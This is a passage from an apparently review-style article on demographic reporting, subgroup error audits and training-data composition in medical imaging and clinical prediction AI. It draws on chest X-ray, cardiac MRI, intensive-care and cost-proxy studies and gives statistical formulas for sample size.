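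| Walston and colleagues | Test data in 545 studies of radiology products | 81% | 8% |
| RSNA | 23 public chest X-ray datasets | not stated | 17% |

The 81% excludes 92 studies of organs such as the breast or prostate, where a comparison between the sexes does not apply.

Reporting of ethnicity depends heavily on the country. Of the 326 non-American studies covered by Otokiti and colleagues, only 22 (7%) gave the ethnicity of their training patients (calculated from their totals). Hospitals in some countries do not routinely record ethnicity, so developers there may have nothing to report.

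A dataset may include patients from a group even if no breakdown is reported. A dataset from a hospital where half the patients are Black looks the same in these surveys as one from a hospital where nearly all are White, if neither reports ethnicity. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the 84% of studies without ethnicity figures have better or worse coverage than the rest.

Even when a study gives demographic figures, they may describe the patients used to test the model rather than those used to train it. *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology*, an earlier review, found the average age of the training patients in only 7 of 27 studies, and their gender in 7. For prospective validation, which tests a model on newly recruited patients, average age was given in 29 of 37 studies and gender in 28. Developers often train on archived images that may have lost their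 link to the patient's record, whereas a prospective study has to enrol people one at a time.

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* found a moderate to high sex imbalance in 53 of the 83 studies that reported sex. Men were the majority in 26 of those 53 and women in the rest, so a single worldwide figure for the share of women would not show the imbalance, because the two groups of studies would cancel out.

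### Results for each subgroup

The number of women or Black patients in a test set is of limited use unless the study also reports how well the model performed for them. Walston and colleagues looked for both in 545 studies, which tested 252 commercial radiology products on patients from outside the training data. They searched in November 2024 for work published since 2010. Of the 545 studies, 392 broke down their patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 gave both the number of patients and the product's performance for the same kind of subgroup, and only eight did so for ethnicity.

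Reporting of performance by subgroup has not clearly become more common. The odds that a study included it rose by an estimated 4% with each year of publication, but the 95% interval runs from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were about as likely to include it as other studies.

The same paper works out how badly a product could perform in a subgroup without this showing in the overall result. Let S be the overall sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the product detects. Let x be the subgroup's share of the sick patients, s its own sensitivity, and t the sensitivity in everybody else. Then

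S = xs + (1 − x)t.

The lowest possible s goes with the highest possible t, which is 1. Setting t = 1 and solving gives

s ≥ 1 − (1 − S)/x.

Lunit Insight CXR, a program that reads chest X-rays, had an average sensitivity of 84% across 27 studies, in which about 47% of the patients were women. If women also made up 47% of the sick patients, the program's sensitivity in women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. Asian patients typically make up 14% of a test set. If they also made up 14% of the sick patients, the program could in principle miss all of them, because it misses 16% of sick patients overall. Both are worst cases calculated from the average sensitivity, and nothing suggests that the program does miss every sick Asian patient.

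Many test sets are also too small to compare subgroups, even if researchers divide them afterwards. Walston and colleagues calculate that a study needs at least 139 patients with the disease in each subgroup to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. If 10% of those tested have tuberculosis, the study needs 1,399 men and 1,399 women. One study with this proportion of cases had 1,232 patients in total. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets in the review may be too small to compare men and women, the two largest subgroups a study could choose.

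### Small samples in cancer research

Training sets can also be small. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* reviewed 62 papers from January to early September 2019, which described 152 models. Half of the models were developed on 647 or fewer patients, and the median number of outcome events, such as deaths, was 195. In a dataset of that size, a group making up a tenth of the patients would supply about 65 people and 20 events.

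The more flexible methods had fewer outcome events for each candidate predictor. Regression models had a median of 8, other machine-learning models 3.4, and ensembles, which combine many models, 1.7. The sample size studies in the previous section recommend the reverse. The papers are now seven years old, but in their 2025 review of cancer prediction models, Collins and colleagues still describe the data behind predictive AI as often too small, with the size rarely justified.

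### Twelve hospitals in one multi-centre dataset

Surveys usually treat a multi-centre dataset as one entry. A breakdown by hospital can look very different from the total, as the figures for eICU in Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, demonstrate. They cover the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 intensive-care stays each:

| Hospital | All stays | Asian | Black | Other | White | Black share |
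|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 4,320 | 61 | 622 | 347 | 3,221 | 15% |
| 167 | 2,107 | 29 | 154 | 421 | 1,503 | 7% |
| 188 | 2,299 | 29 | 517 | 64 | 1,689 | 22% |
| 199 | 2,529 | 3 | 42 | 48 | 2,434 | 2% |
| 243 | 2,812 | 24 | 873 | 83 | 1,831 | 31% |
| 252 | 2,210 | 7 | 152 | 50 | 1,993 | 7% |
| 264 | 3,745 | 31 | 263 | 64 | 3,299 | 7% |
| 300 | 2,370 | 19 | 267 | 84 | 2,000 | 11% |
| 338 | 2,762 | 5 | 41 | 143 | 2,568 | 1% |
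| 420 | 3,425 | 52 | 157 | 276 | 2,940 | 5% |
| 443 | 2,580 | 12 | 1,352 | 83 | 1,119 | 53% |
| 458 | 2,456 | 34 | 747 | 132 | 1,542 | 30% |

The last column leaves out the few stays without a listed ethnicity. Hispanic and Native American patients have no separate column and presumably fall under "Other".

Black patients account for 2% of stays at hospital 199 and 53% at hospital 443. Three hospitals (243, 443 and 458) account for 57% of Black patients' stays in the table but 23% of stays overall. A model's average result for Black patients in these data therefore depends mostly on how well it performs at those three hospitals. If they also treat or record patients differently, the effect of ethnicity is hard to separate from the effect of the hospital. A developer who sets aside hospital 443 for testing removes a quarter of the Black patients' stays from the training data.

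The problem for Asian patients is that the data include too few of them. Hospital 199 has three stays by Asian patients out of 2,529, and all 12 hospitals together have 306. At eICU's overall death rate of about 9%, those 306 stays would include fewer than 30 deaths. The largest group, 61 stays at hospital 73, would include only five or six, so no single hospital in the table could test a model of hospital death on its own Asian patients.

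The mix of patients can also differ within a single hospital. In the MIMIC-IV data that Tan and colleagues used, Black patients made up 9.9% of emergency admissions, 4.5% of elective admissions and 2.2% of urgent admissions. A study of only elective admissions at that hospital would have less than half the share of Black patients that a study of emergency admissions would.

### Reporting standards and legal requirements

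Collins and colleagues recommend that developers follow TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for prediction models, and report every aspect of how they built and tested a model. They also want developers to document where the data came from, how staff collected them and what happened to them afterwards. STANDING Together, an initiative focused on datasets, asks the people who compile them to describe which groups the data include and leave out.

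Standards like these give readers more information about the data but do not improve the data. A developer who trained a model only on data from hospital 199 could comply by stating that 96% of the patients were White. Collins and colleagues also expect developers to justify using data from elsewhere, such as using only American cancer records to build a model for China.

Walston and colleagues point out that clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or a European CE mark, indicates that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but does not establish that it is safe and unbiased for particular subgroups. Manufacturers also do not have to publish their evidence in a peer-reviewed journal. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined public information on 20 products approved in Japan. No product had complete public figures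 for ethnicity or nationality, sex and age in the tests of the software on its own, and 16 had only the number of cases.

Trials after clearance could supply some of the missing information, but few exist. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) reviewed all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025, and found that only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial. Most of the studies Lunde found were observational, with small, homogeneous patient groups and little subgroup analysis.

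Otokiti and colleagues want funders and policymakers to require demographic reporting, with minimum thresholds for representativeness, before paying for AI studies. They compare the situation with clinical trials, where the US National Institutes of Health did not require the studies it funded to include women and minorities until 1994. A threshold would need a reference population, and national shares would suit neither hospital 199 nor hospital 443.

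US policy is currently moving the other way. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) notes that federal requirements are narrowing, but that health systems buying AI tools can demand information from vendors before signing a contract. The paper includes a checklist and sample clauses for doing so, and a brief comparison with the European Union's AI Act. Runquist also advises buyers to make disparities visible once a tool is in use. The evidence behind this advice is most extensive for bias against Black patients, and Runquist identifies gaps for other groups.

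## Audits of trained models: error rates compared between patient groups

In an audit, auditors run a trained model on patients whose outcomes are known and compare its errors between groups. They need only the predictions, the recorded outcomes and each patient's group, so they can examine a commercial product without seeing its training data. Many published audits use chest X-rays, because the public collections are large and researchers can link some of them to patients' ethnicity.

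### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained the same type of neural network on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert, on the NIH collection, and on all three together (707,626 images). Each model predicted a set of diseases and a "no finding" label for X-rays that showed none of them. The researchers had triage in mind: if a hospital uses such a model to sort its queue, patients whose X-rays the model clears will wait longer for a doctor. They therefore compared miss rates. The miss rate here is the share of X-rays with a recorded disease that the model labels "no finding". (The paper calls it the false-positive rate, because "no finding" is the positive prediction.)

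Ethnicity and insurance data were available only for MIMIC-CXR. There, the miss rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was highest for under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. In CheXpert, the model missed disease most often in women and in patients aged 20 to 40. In the NIH collection, the miss rate was highest in men and in patients over 80, although the estimate for over-80s was based on only 37 images. The model trained on all three collections again did worst for women and under-20s, so merging the data did not remove the gaps.

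A group's share of the data explains little of this pattern. Women had a raised miss rate even though they made up 48% of the MIMIC-CXR images. The miss rate was also raised for Black patients (19% of the images) but not for Asian patients (3%). The smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest miss rates.

Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. A model that was worse at reading a group's X-rays would make more errors of both kinds, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models labelled these patients healthy too often. But even a perfectly calibrated model can produce the same pattern at a single threshold if disease is less common in some groups, as it is in young patients.

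The ranking of the groups also depends on the measure. Among patients the models cleared, a smaller share of women than men had a disease, and a smaller share of younger than older patients did. The researchers still consider equal miss rates the right goal, since a missed patient goes untreated whatever the statistical reason. They are sceptical about giving each group its own threshold, partly because small groups have too few patients to set one accurately.

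### Errors in the recorded diagnosis

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the audit could not show underdiagnosis because the researchers had split each collection at random into training and test images. Any error in the training labels would therefore also appear in the test labels.

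Errors in the recorded labels can make an audit favour the worse model. Suppose 100 Black patients have pneumonia, but their radiologists noticed it in only 80 and recorded "no finding" for the other 20. If a model detects all 100 cases, an auditor who relies on the recorded labels will count 20 false alarms. If a second model has learned to miss the same 20 patients as the radiologists did, the auditor will count no errors.

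To describe a gap as underdiagnosis, then, the auditor has to assume that the test labels are largely correct. But the training labels came from the same source, so they would be largely correct as well, and the model could not have learned to underdiagnose from them. Bernhardt and colleagues also point out that software produced the labels from radiologists' written reports. When researchers checked a sample of CheXpert labels against radiologists' own, the F1 score for "no finding" was as low as 0.76. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive labels that are right, and 1 is perfect.)

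Differences in age and base rates could also explain the gaps. In CheXpert, the "no finding" label applies to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on ethnicity, and to 14% to 21% of younger women. Developers can correct for such differences by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds. But if the labels are wrong in one group, developers may have to ask experts to relabel the images.

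### Matching patients by age and disease

The same research group then tested how much of the gap came from the make-up of the test sets. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained models on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and measured their errors by ethnicity. Black patients in these data were younger than White patients on average, and in MIMIC-CXR they more often had no recorded disease (38% of images compared with 29%). The researchers therefore drew new test sets from the original images so that the ethnic groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease rates.

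The table shows miss rates before and after this matching. In the first four rows, a miss is an X-ray with any recorded disease that the model labelled "no finding". In the last four, it is a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) that the model failed to detect.

| Test images | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disease, CheXpert, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Any disease, CheXpert, matched | 20% | 20% | 20% |
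| Any disease, MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Any disease, MIMIC-CXR, matched | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Effusion, CheXpert, original | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| Effusion, CheXpert, matched | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| Effusion, MIMIC-CXR, original | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| Effusion, MIMIC-CXR, matched | 15% | 18% | 20% |

Matching removed nearly all of the gap for "no finding" but little of the gap for effusion. Even before matching, the AUROC for "no finding" was about the same in every group (0.87 to 0.88 in CheXpert). The models ranked Black patients as accurately as other patients, but the common threshold fell at a different point in Black patients' range of scores.

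Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's images. Images of Black patients made up 7% of the CheXpert training data and 18% of the MIMIC-CXR training data. Both models missed disease in 23% of the images of Black patients that showed it in the CheXpert test set, and in 25% of those in the MIMIC-CXR test set. Training on more than twice the share of Black patients made no visible difference, which is evidence against underrepresentation as the main cause of this gap.

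Matching also has a weakness, because the researchers matched patients on recorded diagnoses. If doctors had overlooked more disease in Black patients, the matched groups would have similar records even though the Black patients were sicker. And a hospital's patients are not matched, so its Black patients would still experience the miss rates found before matching.

Large gaps also appear in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* is a 2025 audit of a foundation model, which is a model that developers train on a very large dataset and then use for many tasks. On MIMIC-CXR, the model's miss rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

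### Heart scans balanced by sex but not by ethnicity

The heart scans in UK Biobank, a study of half a million British volunteers, come from nearly equal numbers of men and women, but most of the participants are White. Cardiologists used to spend about 20 minutes per patient outlining the heart's chambers by hand to measure how well it pumps, while AI models now take seconds (King's Health Partners, 2026). In *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2022) trained such a model on 4,410 UK Biobank participants and tested it on 1,250 others.

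They compared the model's outlines with those of human experts using the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (area that both outlines contain) / (area of the first outline + area of the second).

The score is 100% if the outlines are identical and 0% if they do not overlap.

| Group | People in the training data | People in the test data | Mean Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,299 | 655 | 91.4% |
| Women | 2,111 | 595 | 91.3% |
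| White | 3,570 | 1,025 | 92.4% |
| Asian | 313 | 83 | 88.3% |
| Black | 190 | 47 | 86.0% |
| Other | 144 | 34 | 86.0% |
| Mixed | 136 | 34 | 84.5% |
| Chinese | 87 | 27 | 83.8% |

The scores for men and women are almost identical. Among the ethnic groups, the scores follow the same order as the groups' sizes in the training data. Underrepresentation would produce this pattern, and several of the usual alternative explanations are weak here. The researchers excluded people with known heart disease and many other illnesses, so differences in disease rates should matter little. The experts who drew the outlines did not know the participants' ethnicity. Age, body size, blood pressure, heart rate and the laboratory that drew the outlines did not explain the gap either.

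The test groups are small, but the differences between them are large enough to be clear. The mean score for the 27 Chinese participants has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points and differs from the mean for White participants by 8.6 points.

The results for other measures are less consistent. The model's average error in ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, was 2.1 percentage points for White participants, 3.3 for Black participants and 4.0 for Asian participants. It was also larger for women (2.9) than for men (2.1), despite the balanced data. The error in heart muscle mass, however, was about twice as large for White participants as for Black participants.

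Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, looked for differences between the groups that the model could detect. They used scans of 218 Black and 218 White participants, matched for age and sex, and trained a second model to tell the two groups apart, which it did correctly for 96% of the scans. When the researchers cropped the scans tightly around the heart, accuracy fell to 55%, close to guessing. When they blurred the heart and kept the rest, it was still 91%. The distinguishing features were therefore mostly outside the heart, and included fat under the skin and image artefacts, which can arise when body tissue interacts with the scanner's magnetic field.

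Training the outlining model on cropped scans reduced the gap between Black and White participants but did not eliminate it. Underrepresentation plausibly does harm when a group's images also differ from those of other groups. Men's and women's chests differ too, but the model was trained on more than 2,000 of each.

A model can contain information about ethnicity without using it to make a diagnosis. The 2024 study *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models for X-rays, eye images and skin images all contained information about age, race and sex. Glocker and colleagues argue that such a finding is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model bases its predictions on ethnicity. In the heart scans, Lee and colleagues could identify ethnicity from the internal features of an outlining model with about 95% accuracy, whether the model was trained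 on only Black participants, only White participants or a mixture.

### When cost stands in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known audit of a medical algorithm in use. It found a fault unrelated to the number of Black patients in the data. The audit examined a commercial program that US health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as additional appointments and support from dedicated nurses. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

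The health systems wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but no field in a medical record measures need, so the developers had trained the program to predict each patient's costs for the following year. Cost is a convenient substitute because insurers record it for everyone in the same unit, and sicker people usually cost more.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so an auditor who checked the calibration of the program's cost predictions would have found little wrong. But at the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, which the researchers attributed mainly to unequal access to care. They calculated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to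 qualify, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is label bias: an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. More data of the same kind cannot correct it. Write Y for the spending that a patient's health calls for and d for the shortfall caused by poorer access, so that the recorded cost is Y − d. As the training data grow, a flexible model approaches the best possible prediction of the recorded cost, which for a patient with features x is

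E(Y − d | x) = E(Y | x) − E(d | x).

The program did not use race as a predictor. But if features such as past spending reflect the same poor access to care, the model's predictions will include a larger shortfall for Black patients. Training on a hundred times as many records would only make its estimate of Y − d more precise.

The manufacturer confirmed this by repeating the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then trained the program to predict a combination of cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

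Obermeyer and colleagues also trained models of their own on one set of patients, changing only the outcome each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients with the highest predictions when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

### Groups that no demographic field records

Auditors can compare only the groups they think of and have data on. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used a clustering algorithm to look for groups instead. They trained a model to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays from an extended version of CheXpert and tested it on 22,281 images. The algorithm sorted the test images into 15 groups, so that images in the same group had similar visual features and similar predictions from the model.

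Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, and sensitivity from 10% to 98%. Sensitivity varied much less, from 39% to 60%, in comparisons by recorded characteristics such as sex, age, race, body weight and type of image. The way the hospital took the X-ray described the groups better than the patients' demographics did. Images from the front and from the side fell into different groups, as did images taken with the X-ray beam passing from back to front and from front to back. The model detected 59% of enlarged hearts in back-to-front images but 46% in front-to-back images, which make the heart look larger. One of the groups with the lowest accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers.

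Part of the wide range comes from the method. Because the algorithm sorted images partly by the model's predictions, it could put many images that the model classified as positive into one group, where sensitivity would be high and false alarms common. In the group with 61% accuracy, the model detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly identified only 2% of the normal ones. It also ranked the patients in that group poorly, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.86 overall, though sorting by prediction can itself lower the AUROC because patients with similar scores are hard to rank.

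The model was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients (83% and 87%), but it detected 60% of the enlarged hearts in Black patients and only 43% in White patients. It also raised more false alarms for Black patients. Which group the model appears to serve worse therefore depends on whether an auditor compares accuracy or missed disease.

Some of the discovered groups had no explanation in the available records. Auditors can use the algorithm to find such groups, but a radiologist may still have to examine the images to find out what they have in common.

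### How many patients an audit needs

An auditor who measures sensitivity learns only from patients who have the disease. If the model detects a share s of n such patients, the approximate 95% margin is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

A sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points when measured on 30 patients with the disease, and about 1.4 points when measured on 3,000. If one group has 3,000 such patients and the other has 30, the margin of error for the difference in sensitivity between them is still about 14 points, and adding patients to the larger group would barely reduce it.

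This formula works poorly for very small groups. If a model detects all ten of a group's cases, the formula gives a margin of zero. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, runs from 72% to 100% in that case, and from 63% to 90% when the model detects 24 of 30 cases.

Reliable detection of a difference takes more patients than a tolerable margin does. Let s₁ and s₂ be the true sensitivities in two groups. For an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

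n = 7.84 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

patients with the disease. For sensitivities of 80% and 75%, that comes to about 1,090 per group. If the outcome is death in hospital and 9% of patients die, each group needs about 12,100 stays. The 1,700 stays by Native American patients in eICU fall far short of that, even if developers use none of them for training.

Small groups also tend to produce the most extreme results. If a model's true sensitivity is 80% in each of ten groups, and each group has 30 diseased patients in the test set, chance alone will put the highest and lowest measured sensitivities about 22 points apart on average. In the intensive-care data of Roller and colleagues, Hispanic patients made up only 3% of the data and had the highest AUROC of any ethnic group, 0.97, but this was not significantly different from the AUROC for White patients.

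Testing more groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) examined 158 groups of intensive-care patients in a test set of 50,650 admissions, enough groups to expect about eight false alarms without a correction. It compared two models that predict death in hospital, a random forest and a logistic regression, to find the groups in which their AUROCs differed most. It did not compare the patient groups directly. After correction for the number of tests, nine groups stood out, but only one, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough for a reliable result.

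One remedy for small groups is shrinkage, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average:

adjusted estimate = w × (group's own result) + (1 − w) × (overall result).

The weight on a group's own result is T/(T + V), where T is the variance of the true results between groups and V is the sampling variance of the group's result. Suppose true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 80%, and a group of 30 patients has a measured sensitivity of 60%. The weight is then about 0.32, and the adjusted estimate is 74%. With 3,000 patients, the weight would be 0.98 and the estimate would stay near 60%. Shrinkage reduces false alarms, but it can also hide real poor performance in a small group, so Adu Bonsu uses it only as a secondary analysis.

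Published margins can also be too narrow. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained each model five times, tested all five versions on the same images, and calculated their intervals from the differences between versions. These intervals leave out the uncertainty from testing only those patients. The researchers excluded groups with 15 or fewer members, but a group of 16 diseased patients would still have a margin of about 20 points. Repeated images of the same patient can also make margins too narrow. The CheXpert test set of Glocker and colleagues contains 38,240 images from only 12,866 patients, and three X-rays of one person provide less information than X-rays of three people.

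### Rival explanations for a gap

An audit with enough patients and trustworthy labels can show that error rates differ between patient groups, but it cannot by itself show that underrepresentation caused the difference, because at least four other causes can produce the same error rates.

Roller and colleagues also audited a model that sorts ambulance patients in a German emergency department by urgency. The model identified 87% of the most urgent cases among men and 85% among women. But of the patients it assigned to the most urgent class, 27% of the men and 16% of the women belonged there. A lower base rate of these cases among women could by itself produce that difference.

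In a manual check of the same emergency data, about 30% of the recorded urgency levels used as labels were wrong. According to the researchers, staff are known to overrate the urgency of children's cases and underrate that of heart and breathing symptoms. A gap in error rates between children and adults may therefore reflect nurses' and paramedics' rating habits as well as the model's errors.

**Measurement and image acquisition.** The direction of the X-ray beam is one example. *Toward demographic robustness in digital patient twins* (Mahr, Hebich and Weinberger, 2025) mentions another: devices that overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin. A model given these readings may underestimate how ill such patients are. Measuring more patients with the same devices would not restore the lost information, although a model might learn to allow for a consistent error. Missing data can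 have a similar effect. In the emergency department, the model found 86% of the most urgent cases overall but 67% among patients with no recorded age.

A model may perform worse for one patient group because that group's disease is harder to detect. The diseased X-rays that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' models missed were more likely than other diseased X-rays to show a lung lesion and less likely to show an effusion. A group with more lesions would have a higher miss rate even if the model detected lesions equally well in every group. Similarly, the model that Roller and colleagues tested for predicting kidney transplant failure did worse for older patients, possibly because doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, which is less reliable in frail people with little muscle.

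These causes can also act together with underrepresentation. The UK Biobank audit is the best evidence for underrepresentation as a cause because it makes several other explanations less likely, but its ethnic groups differed in more than their numbers. To separate these effects, researchers would need to change a group's share of the training data while keeping the test patients, the labels and the total sample size the same.

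## Controlled experiments on the make-up of the training data

Several research groups have trained the same type of model repeatedly on different mixes of patients, usually without changing the total number. If a model gets worse for women when men's X-rays replace some of the women's, the replacement must be the cause.

When the total number of patients is fixed, lowering a group's share also lowers its number of patients, so the experiment cannot show which of the two matters.

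### Fewer women in chest X-ray training sets

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in the NIH collection, using training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images came from women. The male and female images included the same number of cases of each disease, so different disease rates could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and measured the AUROC for men and women separately.

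Models trained only on men ranked women's X-rays less accurately than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men's X-rays. When a sex made up 25% of the training images, its average AUROC across all the diseases was still significantly lower than with an equal split, but raising the share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference. The researchers saw the same tendency in CheXpert and with two other types of network.

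Including women's X-rays in the training data therefore improves a model's performance for women, but once women's share reaches some point between 25% and 50%, raising it further brings no measurable gain. The original collections may already be near or past that point, since women account for 43.5% of the NIH images and about 40% of CheXpert. Larrazabal and colleagues' result is good evidence that severe underrepresentation of women worsens performance for them, but it does not explain the gaps in models trained on the full collections.

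Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, looked for other causes, including anatomy, in the same two collections. Breast tissue can cast a shadow over the lower lungs, and *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that this makes women's X-rays harder to read, even for radiologists. Weng and colleagues compared the sexes across diseases, datasets and shares of women in the training data. They concluded that imbalance was not the only cause of the gaps, and that the main causes were peculiarities of each dataset rather than anatomy. Balancing the data often reduced the gaps as well as any other method, but did not close all of them. According to Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, performance for women stayed the same or fell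 in some of Weng's experiments as the share of women rose.

A chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat a pneumothorax, is one such peculiarity. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a patient already being treated, so a model can use the drain as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models for both collections were more likely to call an X-ray negative if it showed no drain. They did worse on untreated pneumothorax and on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. If one sex is more often X-rayed before treatment, the model will miss more cases in that sex, however many of its images are in the training data.

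### A group's own patients and everyone else's

The learning curves in the section on statistical theory relate a group's error only to the number of patients from that group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added a term for the whole training set:

error ≈ σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ.

Here n_g is the number of training patients from the group and n is the total number. σ² and τ² set the size of the two parts of the error that more data can reduce, p and q set how fast those parts shrink, and δ is the same floor as in the earlier curves. If developers train a separate model for each group, τ is zero because patients from other groups contribute nothing. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction, σ is zero and only the total number of patients matters.

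Suppose a developer can afford a fixed number of patients and wants the lowest average error in a population where group g makes up a share γ_g. Since n is fixed, the second and third terms do not depend on how the developer divides the sample. At the best division, exchanging one patient for a patient from another group changes nothing, which means that γ_g σ_g² / α_g^(p+1) is the same for every group, where α_g is the group's share of the training data. It follows that

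α_g is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)).

For a group that makes up 10% of the population, and with the same σ in both groups, the best share of the training data depends on p as follows:

| Exponent p | Best share for a group that is 10% of the population |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 32% |

The average error is always lowest when the small group's share of the training data is larger than its share of the population. The faster a group's error falls as its own data increases, the closer the best division is to equal numbers. A developer who wants to reduce the error of the worst-served group may need to give the small group an even larger share.

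Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The model classified lesions as malignant or benign, and the groups were patients aged 55 or over (43% of the population) and younger patients. They kept the training set at 4,092 images and varied the mix from only younger to only older patients. Overall performance fell sharply when less than about 20% of the images came from older patients. It hardly changed between the extremes, although performance within each age group could vary considerably. Developers may therefore be able to improve results for one group without reducing average performance much.

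The researchers then also varied the total number of training images, which let them separate the effect of a group's own images from the effect of the total. For older patients, the fitted error depended only on their own images (p = 0.20). At that rate, halving the error would take 32 times as many images of older patients (2^(1/0.20) = 32), and images of younger patients would contribute almost nothing. Younger patients did benefit from older patients' images. The part of their error that depended on the total shrank faster (q = 0.30) than the part that depended on their own images (p = 0.13).

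In the three non-medical datasets where both parts mattered, the exponent on the total was again the larger one. In such cases, data from anyone help at first, but their benefit runs out sooner than that of the group's own data. After that, only data from the group's own patients can reduce the remaining error.

The exponents are unreliable, because quite different values can fit the same results. The formula for the best division also assumes the same p in every group, which did not hold for the skin lesions. Rolf and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and using it to plan a dataset of 40,000. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

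### A straight line in anomaly detection

An anomaly detector learns only from X-rays without disease and gives a high score to any image that differs from them. Hospitals could use one to sort incoming images without first labelling thousands of cases of each disease. But if the training data contain few women, a healthy woman's X-ray may also get a high score.

In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH collection. They varied the share of one sex or age group from 0% to 100% of a training set of constant size, and did the same for Black and White patients in MIMIC-CXR. In each test set, half the images showed disease and the groups were equal in size. They trained 1,560 models in all.

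They scored each group with a measure they call the subgroup AUROC. It is the probability that a random diseased patient from the whole test set gets a higher anomaly score than a random healthy patient from the group. A low value means that the detector often misclassifies the group's healthy members as diseased.

This measure rose roughly in a straight line with the group's share of the training data. The correlation was 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. Going from no women to only women in the training data raised the measure for women by about 0.09, and the same change for men raised theirs by about 0.05. The researchers could estimate the result for any mix from the results at the two extremes, with an average error of about 0.006.

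Models trained on equal numbers of men and women scored significantly higher for men in all three collections; in the NIH data, the scores were 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. The gap was smallest when women made up 70% of the training data in CheXpert, 80% in MIMIC-CXR and 100% in the NIH collection. With equal shares of older (61 and over) and younger (31 and under) patients, the models performed better for older patients in CheXpert and the NIH collection, but worse for them in MIMIC-CXR. With equal shares of Black and White patients, there was no significant gap between the two groups.

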